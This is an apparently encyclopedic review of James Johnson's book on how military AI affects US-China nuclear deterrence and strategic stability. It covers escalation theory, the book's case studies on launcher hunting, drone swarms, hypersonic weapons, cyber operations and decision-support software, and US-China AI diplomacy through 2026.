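# James Johnson's "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare: The USA, China, and Strategic Stability"

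## The book and the ideas about nuclear deterrence behind it

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare: The USA, China, and Strategic Stability* is an academic book by James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen. Manchester University Press published it in September 2021 and released a paperback in August 2024. In about 230 pages, it examines how military use of artificial intelligence (AI) affects relations between nuclear-armed states. Most of it concerns the United States and China. Johnson argues that military AI could make nuclear war between the two more likely, mainly because it strengthens existing weapons and gives each side new reasons for fear and misjudgement.

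Johnson worked in finance for twenty years before he entered academic life, according to *OE in high places*, a profile by his old school, QE Barnet. Mark Grzegorzewski's review of the book also mentions a long career in China. Johnson earned a doctorate in politics and international relations at the University of Leicester, and in 2018 he published a book on US-China military relations under President Obama. The speaker biography *Dr. James Johnson* lists the posts that followed: a research fellowship at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, an assistant professorship at Dublin City University, and a non-resident fellowship at West Point's Modern War Institute. He was a lecturer at Aberdeen by the time *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* appeared.

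Much of the book began as journal articles. The University of Aberdeen's list of Johnson's publications includes articles from 2019 and 2020 on Chinese competition with American military technology, drone swarms, AI in cyber conflict and the delegation of strategic decisions to machines. Their titles closely match those of chapters 3, 6, 7 and 8. Johnson's view of AI also became more guarded. In *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare* (2019), he expected AI to have a "deterministic and potentially transformative influence" on military power. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (2020), he thought that AI by itself was unlikely to fundamentally change strategic competition, and the book takes this later view.

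### Why deterrence needs weapons that can survive an attack

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if the weapons would survive the attack, as a case from before the nuclear age shows. In 1941 the United States kept B-17 bombers in the Philippines, partly in the hope that the threat of a counterattack would deter Japan. According to a lecture on deterrence by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the bombers were lined up for a quick take-off, which made them easy to hit. Japanese aircraft struck first and destroyed them on the ground. Japan had larger reasons for going to war, so the bombers cannot be said to have caused the attack. But they did not prevent it, and their exposure gave Japan something to gain from striking first.

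Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued for its importance in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 paper for the research institute RAND. He complained that people confused deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. A large arsenal may deter nobody, since one old atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Wohlstetter wrote. This is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move them around on trucks, and why Johnson is so interested in any technology that could find those submarines and trucks.

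The Philippine case also shows how the fear of losing weapons can create a reason to use them. If an American commander had believed that Japanese aircraft would arrive within the hour, he would have expected bombers left on the ground to be destroyed, while those that took off at once might still hit something. He would have had a reason to attack first without wanting a war, even if the warning were false. Strategists call this pressure to "use or lose" the weapons. Between nuclear powers, it can work on both sides, because a government that suspects its rival is under this pressure has a reason to act even sooner. The pressure depends more on belief than on fact, so leaders who wrongly think their missiles are exposed feel it as strongly as those who are right.

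In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), another of the articles behind the book, Johnson listed China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia among the nuclear states that are less confident in their second-strike capability. He wrote that Chinese analysts generally assume the United States intends to undermine their country's relatively small deterrent with advanced conventional weapons and missile defences.

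Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces, with either nuclear or conventional weapons. The conventional kind matters a good deal for the book because most of the weapons Johnson examines are not nuclear, and a conventional explosive that destroys a nuclear launcher deprives the opponent of it as surely as a nuclear weapon would.

Strategic stability, the term in the book's subtitle, means that nuclear-armed rivals feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Johnson concedes in the same article that scholars have never agreed on how to define or measure it, but his own definition, an absence of incentives for any country to launch a nuclear first strike, is close to what others use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes it in much the same way. He adds that stable rivals may still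 go to war, but only if at least one of them has decided that a threat to its core interests leaves no other choice.

A state can damage this stability without meaning to. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe, or appears to. In one of Johnson's examples, a government uses AI to protect its nuclear forces, and its rival sees the same equipment as a threat to its own ability to retaliate.

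### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

Johnson is less concerned about a surprise nuclear attack than about a conventional war that escalates. Following RAND, he defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn pictured it as a ladder of 44 rungs. Some rungs are separated by "firebreaks", points at which the parties might hold back, and the most important firebreak is between conventional and nuclear weapons.

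In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND distinguished deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation. Johnson uses the same distinction in *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2021), an article published a month after the book. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a threshold, perhaps to show resolve or stave off defeat. It is accidental when, for instance, a weapon goes off by mistake or a crew fires without authority. It is inadvertent when one side acts intentionally but crosses a line that it did not know mattered to the other. This kind is harder to foresee because everyone may be following orders.

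Johnson's 2020 article on nuclear warfare gives an example. In a war with China, American forces would have a strong incentive to attack mobile missiles and their command systems to win the conventional fight. Some of those systems probably serve China's nuclear forces too. Strategists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement (Johnson also uses "commingling"). Even if Washington wanted only a conventional victory, Beijing could see the attacks as a counterforce campaign or the start of a nuclear attack, and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

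Johnson admits that the categories overlap. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed American missiles approaching. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. If Soviet leaders had fired, their decision would have been deliberate but caused by an accident. A third party can also trigger escalation. Johnson imagines hackers who break into a state's nuclear command system under a false flag, so that the victim blames its main rival and expects an attack. He calls this catalytic escalation.

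Johnson draws on the political scientist Barry Posen, who attributed inadvertent escalation to the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and offensive military doctrine. All three causes are older than computers, and Johnson asks how AI would affect them.

### What Johnson means by AI

In the opening chapter, Johnson notes that AI has no generally accepted definition and quotes official American ones, such as the Defense Department's, which covers machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. He warns against definitions so narrow that they understate what the technology can do, or so broad that they fail to pick out anything distinctive. He uses "AI" as a universal term for improving the performance of automated systems on complex tasks, including perception, reasoning, learning, language and the control of robots. This definition is broad enough to include both software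 that guides a missile by recognising images and a program that advises a general. It allows Johnson to treat very different machines in one book, but it also means that "AI" seldom refers to any single mechanism.

Johnson considers only narrow AI, meaning AI built for a limited range of tasks. Most of it is machine learning, in which a program derives its procedures from large sets of examples, so programmers don't have to write every rule. He leaves out artificial general intelligence, which could work on almost any problem, as people do. He acknowledges that the boundary may blur, because work on narrow applications often brings researchers somewhat closer to general ones.

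Johnson writes that military AI is more akin to electricity, radio or radar than to a weapon. Radar, for example, makes guns more effective by helping gunners aim. If the comparison is sound, we can judge AI's effect on nuclear stability only by examining the weapons, sensors and command systems it might improve, and how each improvement would affect a rival's confidence.

Two of the book's technical premises reflect the state of AI in 2021, before general-purpose language models came into wide use. The first is that AI is brittle, meaning that it works only within tightly defined problems, cannot reliably handle novel situations and cannot dependably detect errors or deliberate manipulation in complex data. Johnson's 2020 article on nuclear warfare cites an example from Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an image-recognition program mistook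 a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat. People rarely make that mistake, and they seldom repeat their own mistakes in quite the same way, whereas many AI systems might fail at the same moment and keep failing. The second premise is that general AI was at least several decades away, if it was feasible at all, which Johnson presented as the opinion of most experts.

Because Johnson assumes that AI systems are brittle and that general AI is not in prospect, he sees the near-term risk as coming from governments that deploy unreliable systems too early or misjudge what their own or their rivals' systems can do. Things could go badly wrong in these ways even if no machine develops aims of its own.

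### Structure and method

The book has three parts. Part I, "Destabilizing AI renaissance", introduces military AI (chapter 1) and then places the technology in the "second nuclear age" (chapter 2), the period since the Cold War in which a growing number of nuclear powers have had to take one another into account. Part II, "Military AI superpowers", is about the two main rivals, the United States and China. Chapter 3 covers the challenge to America's lead in military technology, and chapter 4 covers the stability of a crisis between the two countries. Part III, "Nuclear instability redux?", contains case studies on the hunt for hidden nuclear weapons (chapter 5), drone swarms and the very fast, manoeuvrable missiles known as hypersonic weapons (chapter 6), AI in cyber operations (chapter 7) and the delegation of strategic decisions to machines (chapter 8). The conclusion is about managing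 an AI future.

When Johnson wrote the book, there was no record of AI in a nuclear crisis to study, so he argues by inference from technical literature, military doctrine, and what strategists, especially American and Chinese ones, expect or fear. He typically starts with a capability, such as a network of sensors that might find mobile missile launchers. He then asks what an armed force would do with it and how a rival that relies on those launchers would react, and infers from the answers whether the pressure to strike first would grow.

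Johnson acknowledges that some conjecture is unavoidable. In *A Threat to Strategic Stability*, he also cautioned that his cases do not assume armed forces will manage to field the weapons in the near term, and that researchers disagree about how serious the operational obstacles are. Reasoning of this kind can show that a path to nuclear use exists and that each step would make sense to the people taking it. It cannot show how likely anyone is to follow that path, and there is still little evidence on that question. In 2026 Horowitz still thought an empirical assessment impossible because the integration of AI into the nuclear domain was at too early a stage.

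## Why Johnson thinks AI could unsettle US–China nuclear deterrence

The first of the four core claims in Johnson's book is that AI alone has few strategic effects but multiplies those of other weapons. For example, image-recognition software in a missile's targeting system may help the missile hit a launcher that used to be safe because it kept moving. The launcher's owner then has less time to decide what to do. In *A Threat to Strategic Stability*, Johnson described AI as amplifying trends that came with the computer revolution, such as faster warfare and the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems. He thinks these trends would probably have happened without AI.

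If AI works mainly inside other weapons, a rival has trouble judging how much it adds. Satellites can photograph a missile launcher but not the quality of its software, so governments have to guess. Johnson therefore claims that beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do. *In the AI age, the world must work together* (Johnson, 2021) gives the example of drone swarms that would create distrust if a nuclear rival believed they were intended for or capable of a disarming nuclear strike, even though they were neither.

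Competition among several nuclear powers makes such guesses more dangerous. There are now nine, with different interests and different ideas of their place in the world, and equipment that one state buys to counter a single rival can frighten others. For example, if the United States built a network of sensors to find North Korean launchers, China would have to consider whether it could also find Chinese ones. Johnson thinks states in this position tend to assume the worst, especially where one of them rejects the status quo, as in maritime Asia.

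Johnson thinks the most pressing risk is that fear of falling behind will lead states to adopt unsafe and unverified AI around nuclear weapons too early. He admits that commanders, who want tight control over escalation, should in theory oppose giving machines much authority, but he expects competition to overcome their caution. This is the weakest step in the argument, because armed forces also have strong reasons to protect their nuclear weapons from faulty software. Horowitz, for example, expects states confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI.

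Johnson is more worried about AI making conventional weapons somewhat better at finding and hitting targets, and about the people who have to interpret those weapons, than about a machine seizing the nuclear missiles. He calls this thesis counter-intuitive because people have learned from films such as *The Terminator* to fear the machine.

### The technology race

In chapter 3, Johnson asks why Washington sees Chinese progress in AI as a threat to its lead. Much of AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Software that helps a car recognise a pedestrian may also help a drone recognise a tank. American officials therefore have to worry about Chinese advances in machine learning, robotics or telecommunications, even those from companies that sell nothing to the army. They also fear losing the first-mover advantage, the benefit of fielding a technology before others can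 copy or counter it.

Johnson expects the gap between the two countries to narrow because they are competing across so many dual-use technologies. Commercial software and published research cross borders much more easily than the design of a stealth bomber, which a government can keep secret for decades. The evidence since the book's publication is mixed. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, judged that China's effort to build its own AI chips was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

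Johnson doubts that a narrower gap would calm both governments by easing their fear of being outclassed. He argues that better intelligence from AI would steady nuclear rivals only if they had equal access to it, shared confidence in its accuracy and had benign intentions. A shrinking lead also gives the leading country a reason to hurry. Johnson quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but that a competitor more willing to do so could test this restraint.

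### How a conventional strike could become a nuclear crisis

Chapter 4 focuses on the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces, which could make an American attack on China's conventional missiles look like an attack on its nuclear forces. AI could worsen this existing problem because software that identifies conventional launchers may also identify nuclear ones, and faster targeting leaves less time to find out what the attacker intends.

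The two countries also have different ideas about how wars escalate. According to Johnson, strategists on both sides assume that they can contain a conflict through escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at each higher level of fighting so that the opponent backs down. Chinese doctrine favours seizing the initiative early in a conventional war. Chinese strategists are also very confident in their country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which they regard as a firebreak between conventional and nuclear war. They may therefore underestimate how alarming their conventional moves look to Washington.

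American strategists worry more than Chinese analysts that a small conventional war could turn nuclear, but seem less worried about controlling a nuclear war once it has begun. Chinese analysts doubt that anyone could control one, and China's operational doctrine contains no plans for a limited nuclear war. In a crisis, Washington could therefore both overestimate the chance that China will use nuclear weapons and underestimate the scale of Chinese retaliation if the United States uses them.

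Mistrust gives each side a reason to choose the more frightening interpretation of the other's actions. Johnson reports that China fears its early-warning systems would miss a disarming first strike, so it gives priority to not missing one. Tuning a detector this way is likely to produce more false alarms. Chinese analysts also regard a cyber intrusion into nuclear command systems as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wants to spy.

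An invented crisis, offered purely as an illustration, shows how these steps might connect:

1. China blockades Taiwan, and American drones begin to map missile units along the Chinese coast. The Americans care only about the conventional missiles that threaten their ships, but some of the launchers can fire nuclear missiles too.
2. Chinese officers have heard that American software can identify a mobile launcher within minutes. They cannot check this, so they assume that it is true and scatter the launchers. Because of the no-first-use pledge, they don't expect the move to look like preparation for a nuclear attack.
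3. In Washington, where officials doubt the pledge, an analysis program flags the movement as exactly that. The president orders a conventional strike on the command post that directs the coastal missiles.
4. The same post relays orders to nuclear units. When it goes silent, Beijing cannot tell whether the Americans have finished or are clearing the way for an attack on its nuclear forces, and it comes under pressure to use the weapons before losing them.

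People make every important decision in this scenario, and none of them wants a nuclear war. The software for finding launchers doesn't have to work, because the Chinese officers react to what they believe it can do. AI adds to both sides' fears and shortens the time they have to decide, but the crisis could happen without it, since nuclear and conventional forces would still be entangled and the two sides would still mistrust each other.

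### Prosaic effects and inherent dangers

Johnson calls military AI inherently destabilizing, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that its near-term effects will be "prosaic". If AI merely improves existing weapons, it is odd to call AI itself destabilizing.

In his article on nuclear warfare, Johnson traces the instability to four characteristics of AI: machine speed, bias, vulnerability to cyberattack and non-human decision-making. He illustrates the danger of speed with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Financial markets have authorities that can impose fail-safe rules, but there is no comparable authority over two countries whose automated defences start reacting to each other.

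Johnson's claim about beliefs connects the two descriptions. Suppose a new program helps an air force find one hidden launcher in ten. This prosaic improvement could have a large effect if the launchers' owner believes the program can find nine in ten and puts its missiles on higher alert in response.

This partly resolves the tension, but it also undermines the word "inherently", because an effect that depends on what a rival believes is not a property of the software. Washington would hardly worry about the same program in British hands. Johnson also concedes that AI could be stabilising, since uncertainty about an opponent's AI might make a state more cautious in a crisis, and AI might help to defend military networks against intruders.

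Some dangers arise whatever a rival believes. If an early-warning program mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, the error is dangerous if the program's own operators believe it, even if nobody abroad knows the program exists. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for its errors, makes them more likely to believe it. Johnson's argument therefore depends on both exaggerated fear of the other side's AI and exaggerated trust in one's own.

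Johnson's strongest real example is China's 2016 seizure of an American underwater drone, which China described as a hazard to navigation. The United States called the seizure unlawful, and China returned the drone after several days of diplomatic argument. Johnson thinks the episode shows how easily new technology in contested waters could cause inadvertent escalation, since the two countries had no agreed rules for it. But the example gives his argument only modest support, because the dispute ended peacefully and concerned the drone's legal status and presence rather than any decision made by AI. A more defensible version of his thesis would be that AI tends to destabilize relations between nuclear rivals that already distrust each other, particularly if they deploy it too early.

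### What Johnson recommends and what governments have done

If false beliefs cause much of the damage, governments could reduce it by telling each other more. Johnson wants the great powers, above all the United States and China, to coordinate confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to one another. He also calls for an international framework of norms, regulation and transparency for present and future military AI, and for a public debate less fixated on killer robots. These aims are broad, and he does not specify which systems states should restrict or how anyone would verify the restrictions.

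In the same article, Johnson also writes that confidence-building can succeed only if all parties have benign intentions. This condition is awkward because, by his own account, Washington and Beijing do not believe each other's intentions are benign. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sets a less demanding condition, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union used such measures as rivals during the Cold War. Horowitz likewise thinks that a shared interest in avoiding inadvertent war may be enough. That view seems better, and it makes Johnson's remedy more practical than his own condition would allow.

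Horowitz notes that France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have since said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Of the states Johnson thought most likely to be tempted by automation (China, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea), Horowitz's examples include only China. In February 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed. Horowitz regards it as a start on shared norms for military AI in general.

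In November 2023 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping announced that their governments would discuss the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva about six months later. According to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American export controls. Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but no others followed. The technology rivalry described in chapter 3 had hindered talks meant to address the risks of AI.

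In November 2024, at their last meeting of Biden's presidency, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI. The promise was therefore easy to make, though it is still useful as a common starting point. It does little about the dangers that most concern Johnson, and both governments could have kept it throughout the fictional Taiwan crisis. Those dangers arise earlier, in the sensors, analysis programs and conventional strikes that shape what leaders believe.

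Progress resumed slowly under President Donald Trump. China raised the possibility of cooperating on AI when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that no further talks on it had taken place by May 2026. That month the two leaders agreed in Beijing to build a relationship of "strategic stability". *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that Beijing applies the phrase to the whole relationship, including trade, not only to nuclear weapons. China had already refused to discuss the size of its growing nuclear arsenal at that summit, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026).

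In September 2026 the two governments went further and established a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development, but it is close to the confidence-building that Johnson proposed. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the next summit that the two sides also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release. This has some relevance to premature adoption, although testing a model before release differs from testing a military system built on it.

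Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. If both sides keep to it, the agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, because it would cover conventional attacks. But neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A person who approves whatever a machine recommends is still "involved", so the agreement offers little protection against automation bias. It also leaves both countries free to attack command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

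## The four military uses of AI that Johnson examines

Washington and Beijing have promised to keep people involved in military decisions. Johnson's four case studies examine the technology surrounding these decision-makers: sensors that search for nuclear weapons, drones and hypersonic missiles that might attack those weapons, cyber operations against the networks that control them, and software that advises commanders. His journal articles on these subjects contain much of the technical detail, including other analysts' doubts about whether some of these systems would work.

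### Chapter 5: hunting for submarines and mobile missiles

A truck-mounted missile survives because the enemy doesn't know where it is. To find it, an attacker has to survey a very large area repeatedly and pick out the launcher from everything else on the road.

Surveying has become much cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a plan, studied by the US Congressional Budget Office in 2007, to track mobile launchers with 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE has since launched 18 small radar satellites at $5–10 million each. These cover roughly a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the planned ones, but hundreds or thousands of them could keep a persistent watch. Radar matters because ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together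 over land for only about 30% of the hours in a year.

Machine learning could help to sort the images. In an invented example, 100 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 similar trucks, and a program recognises 99% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the trucks. It would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in eleven would be a launcher, and the list would be a poor basis for an attack. But analysts would have about 1,100 vehicles to follow instead of 100,100, and radio signals or the location of known bases might shorten the list further. Johnson expects future systems to combine many sources like this, and to predict where missiles will be as well as recognise them.

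A rival can only guess how well the program works, so it may become afraid long before the program is good enough for a sensible government to risk its survival on it. A calculation made for this reference, not by Johnson, shows how wide that gap can be. It assumes an attack on 100 launchers, each with the same independent probability of being destroyed.

| Probability of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
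|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

At 0.90, the attacker is almost certain to leave at least one launcher that can fire back. But the owner would be left with about 10 of its 100 launchers, and their missiles must still get past any missile defences. This gives the owner a reason to build more missiles, scatter them earlier in a crisis or fire them sooner, even though the attack would be reckless. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, similarly argues that states can offset better tracking by enlarging their nuclear forces, which feeds arms races.

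The assumption of independence matters because launchers often share the same fate. Suppose the attack destroys every launcher nine times in ten, and none the tenth time because new camouflage has fooled the software. Each launcher still has a 0.90 probability of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still 10, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.003% to 90%. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives a practical reason to expect launchers to share a fate. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attack without warning could catch them together. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the probability of destroying each launcher. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that it could know this, since a defender may not practise all its countermeasures where others can watch.

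They have other reasons for scepticism. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like a common semi-truck. Even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones. Generative AI could also produce decoy radio transmissions. Even after being found, a launcher could move before it was hit, because long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive and American ones cannot receive new target information in flight. To destroy a launcher confined to a single road, an attacker might need up to a dozen nuclear warheads, and several dozen for one that could use several roads or drive across country.

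Training data are another problem. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson (a different Johnson) pointed out that there are far fewer images of mobile launchers than of commercial trucks, according to the security website War on the Rocks. This objection has probably weakened as AI models have become better at learning from a few examples, though missile flight times have not changed.

Submarines are even harder to find. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that radar, which some people hope will detect submarines from the waves they raise on the surface, could not detect one this way if it were moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres. An attacker would also have to complete several tasks at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists destroying the submarines within minutes, destroying the mobile launchers and preventing the victim from launching on warning, which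 means firing before the attacking warheads land.

Johnson accepts much of this. In *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (2020), he and Krabill wrote that AI could not yet credibly threaten a state's second-strike capability. But he argues that the mere belief that it can does damage, especially where one side's forces are much weaker. China has good reason to worry. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China's six missile submarines are far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. China also has only a few bombers that may be able to carry nuclear missiles, so much of its deterrent depends on land-based launchers.

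Fetter and Sankaran partly agree with Johnson despite their technical objections. They think a capable state should be able to use camouflage and deception to defeat persistent tracking, but they are unsure whether governments will trust those measures enough to avoid building more weapons.

### Chapter 6: drone swarms and hypersonic weapons

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so the rest can carry on if the enemy shoots some down. One cheap drone is little threat to an advanced fighter aircraft, but hundreds might overwhelm the defences around an airfield or a missile base. Johnson's article on strategic stability describes four operations that swarms might carry out:

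- They could search for scattered mobile launchers, nuclear or conventional, and the command systems that support them.
- They could help conventional and nuclear missiles to reach their targets, by improving targeting and getting past missile defences.
- They could jam or destroy air defences and early-warning systems, and so clear the way for a larger attack. A defender could also use a swarm as a wall of decoys and interceptors against incoming missiles.
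- At sea, drones in the air, on the surface and underwater could hunt submarines together, or protect them from hunters.

Of the four uses, hunting submarines with drones would upset nuclear deterrence the most if it worked, but Johnson also reports the most serious doubts about it. Drones' sensors are unlikely to detect deeply submerged submarines reliably. Batteries limit the range of both the drones and their sensors, and missile submarines roam so widely that even a large swarm might have a negligible chance of encountering one. Communication is difficult because seawater absorbs most radio waves, and sound carries much less information. Long-range drones are also too slow to follow a submarine for long.

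Some experts Johnson cited in 2020 did not expect a reliable system for at least a decade, while others were more optimistic. Batteries and sensors can improve in that time, but the physical properties of seawater will remain a constraint.

Johnson replies that a swarm could wait at chokepoints that submarines pass through after leaving port, instead of searching the whole ocean. John Gower, a retired British rear admiral whom Johnson quotes, thought a fairly even spread of sensors might make it feasible to search the open ocean. The chokepoint argument is more convincing, and it applies better to China than to the United States because China's submarines are noisier and fewer. But for the same reason, they may already be exposed to American and allied forces, so swarms would worsen a weakness that China had before AI.

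Underwater drones could cause escalation even if they were not searching for missile submarines. Johnson imagines American drones programmed to threaten only China's conventional attack submarines. Chinese commanders could not verify this limit, so if one of their missile submarines failed to report, they might conclude that the Americans had begun destroying their nuclear forces.

The chapter's other subject is hypersonic weapons, which travel long distances through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Johnson focuses mainly on boost-glide weapons, which a rocket lifts and releases to glide and maneuver toward their targets. They move too fast for anyone to steer by hand, so China, Russia and others are developing machine-learning systems to control them. Johnson also expects AI to help these weapons track moving targets.

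If China detected an American glider, it might not know whether the weapon was heading for China, what it would hit there, or whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Johnson calls these destination, target and warhead ambiguity, and thinks a government facing all three would probably assume the worst. Better early warning might either reassure Beijing that its forces would survive or give it more time to worry about an object it could not identify.

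Fetter and Sankaran think the alarm about these weapons is largely misplaced. A glider takes about 19 minutes to travel 6,000 kilometres, compared with 25 for a warhead on a normal ballistic path, but a ballistic missile on a lower path would arrive sooner than either. Ground radar does detect gliders later. In their example of a Russian attack on American missile silos, the president would have 2 minutes to decide after radar confirmed the attack, instead of 14. That would matter only if the attacker had hundreds of gliders, and the United States could respond by accepting confirmation from a second satellite system. Perhaps the most significant difference, in their view, is that gliders can evade the American defences that intercept warheads in space. They expect this to strengthen deterrence, because it makes retaliation more certain.

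Their reassurance applies best to Russian and Chinese gliders that carry nuclear warheads. American gliders are meant to carry conventional ones, so Beijing would have to guess about the warhead as well as the target. Even then, uncertainty about the target is dangerous only if the victim retaliates before impact, and that uncertainty may give leaders a reason to wait. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether China adopts a policy of launching on warning, which would make Johnson's scenario much more plausible. Johnson notes in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020) that some Chinese military publications have suggested China may adopt such a policy.

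### Chapter 7: AI in cyber operations

Nuclear command, control and communications are the people, sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to detect attacks and to order or withhold nuclear use. An arsenal that survives an attack is of little use if orders cannot reach it. Johnson (2019) argues in *The AI-cyber nexus* that AI will make these systems harder to protect and will therefore make cyber operations against them more escalatory.

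An intruder in a network might read, alter or block messages. Finding a way into a well-defended network takes much skilled work, and Johnson expects AI to do more of it. An attacker could also tamper with the examples from which a warning program learns. The program may later misread what its sensors detect, while its operators see nothing wrong. Johnson and Krabill cite a workshop whose participants concluded that such tampering could undermine a whole network of programs as well as individual results.

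A cyber intrusion can cause escalation even without sabotage. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that states have reasons to enter a rival's nuclear networks for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. A state that discovers an intruder may be unable to tell which purpose the intrusion serves. If this happens in a crisis, the state may put its nuclear weapons on higher alert, which the other side could mistake for preparation to attack. Chinese analysts worry about this more than Russian ones, who tend to regard their command network as relatively isolated.

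If an intrusion goes undiscovered, the victim still believes it can retaliate and may take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid, while the intruder may overestimate how much of the victim's arsenal it can disable. Johnson and Krabill also imagine a state hiring hackers to plant a fake video in another country's intelligence system. The video shows a rival's generals planning a first strike, and the deceived country deliberately escalates.

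The evidence for this is thin. Johnson and Krabill's examples of successful attacks include hackers taking control of a Jeep and a Tesla. In another article, Johnson adds malware that infected the control systems of American drones in 2011. None of these attacks was on a nuclear command network. Johnson and Krabill describe AI's impact on nuclear security as "largely theoretical", and they expect defenders to benefit too, from programs that detect unusual activity or find flaws before an attacker does.

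They again answer that fear is enough. This is more persuasive here than in the hunt for launchers, because a launcher's owner can at least count a rival's satellites and test its own camouflage, while a network's owner can never be sure that nobody has broken in. But such doubt can also prevent a war, because an officer who suspects tampering has a reason to disbelieve a warning, much as Petrov did in 1983.

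### Chapter 8: advice to the people who decide

Johnson thinks commanders are unlikely to knowingly give a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. He is more concerned about software that only advises them. Suppose a president learns that missile launchers are moving in a rival country. A program has already selected which satellite images to show, rated an attack as probable, and ranked the possible responses by their chance of success. The president can reject all of it, but with ten minutes to decide, he or she has little time to look for evidence the program left out.

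In his article on delegating decisions, Johnson draws on psychology to explain why people might not check a machine's output carefully. They are slow to trust a machine, but once it has been right often enough, automation bias may keep them trusting it even after evidence of a mistake appears. US Army investigators found that this bias contributed to incidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft. Adding a person to check the machine doesn't seem to solve the problem, because people who share a task with a machine may make less effort, just as they do when they share it with colleagues. However, in one set of studies, participants trained about automation bias were less likely to make certain kinds of error.

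Machine learning is particularly hard to apply to nuclear warning because there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train a program on. Designers would have to rely almost entirely on simulations, which would reflect their own assumptions about what an attack would look like. Johnson also doubts that a program could interpret the signals rivals send each other in a crisis. For example, it might detect that a government has moved forces, but not that the government is trying to show it will not back down while it looks for a way to avoid war.

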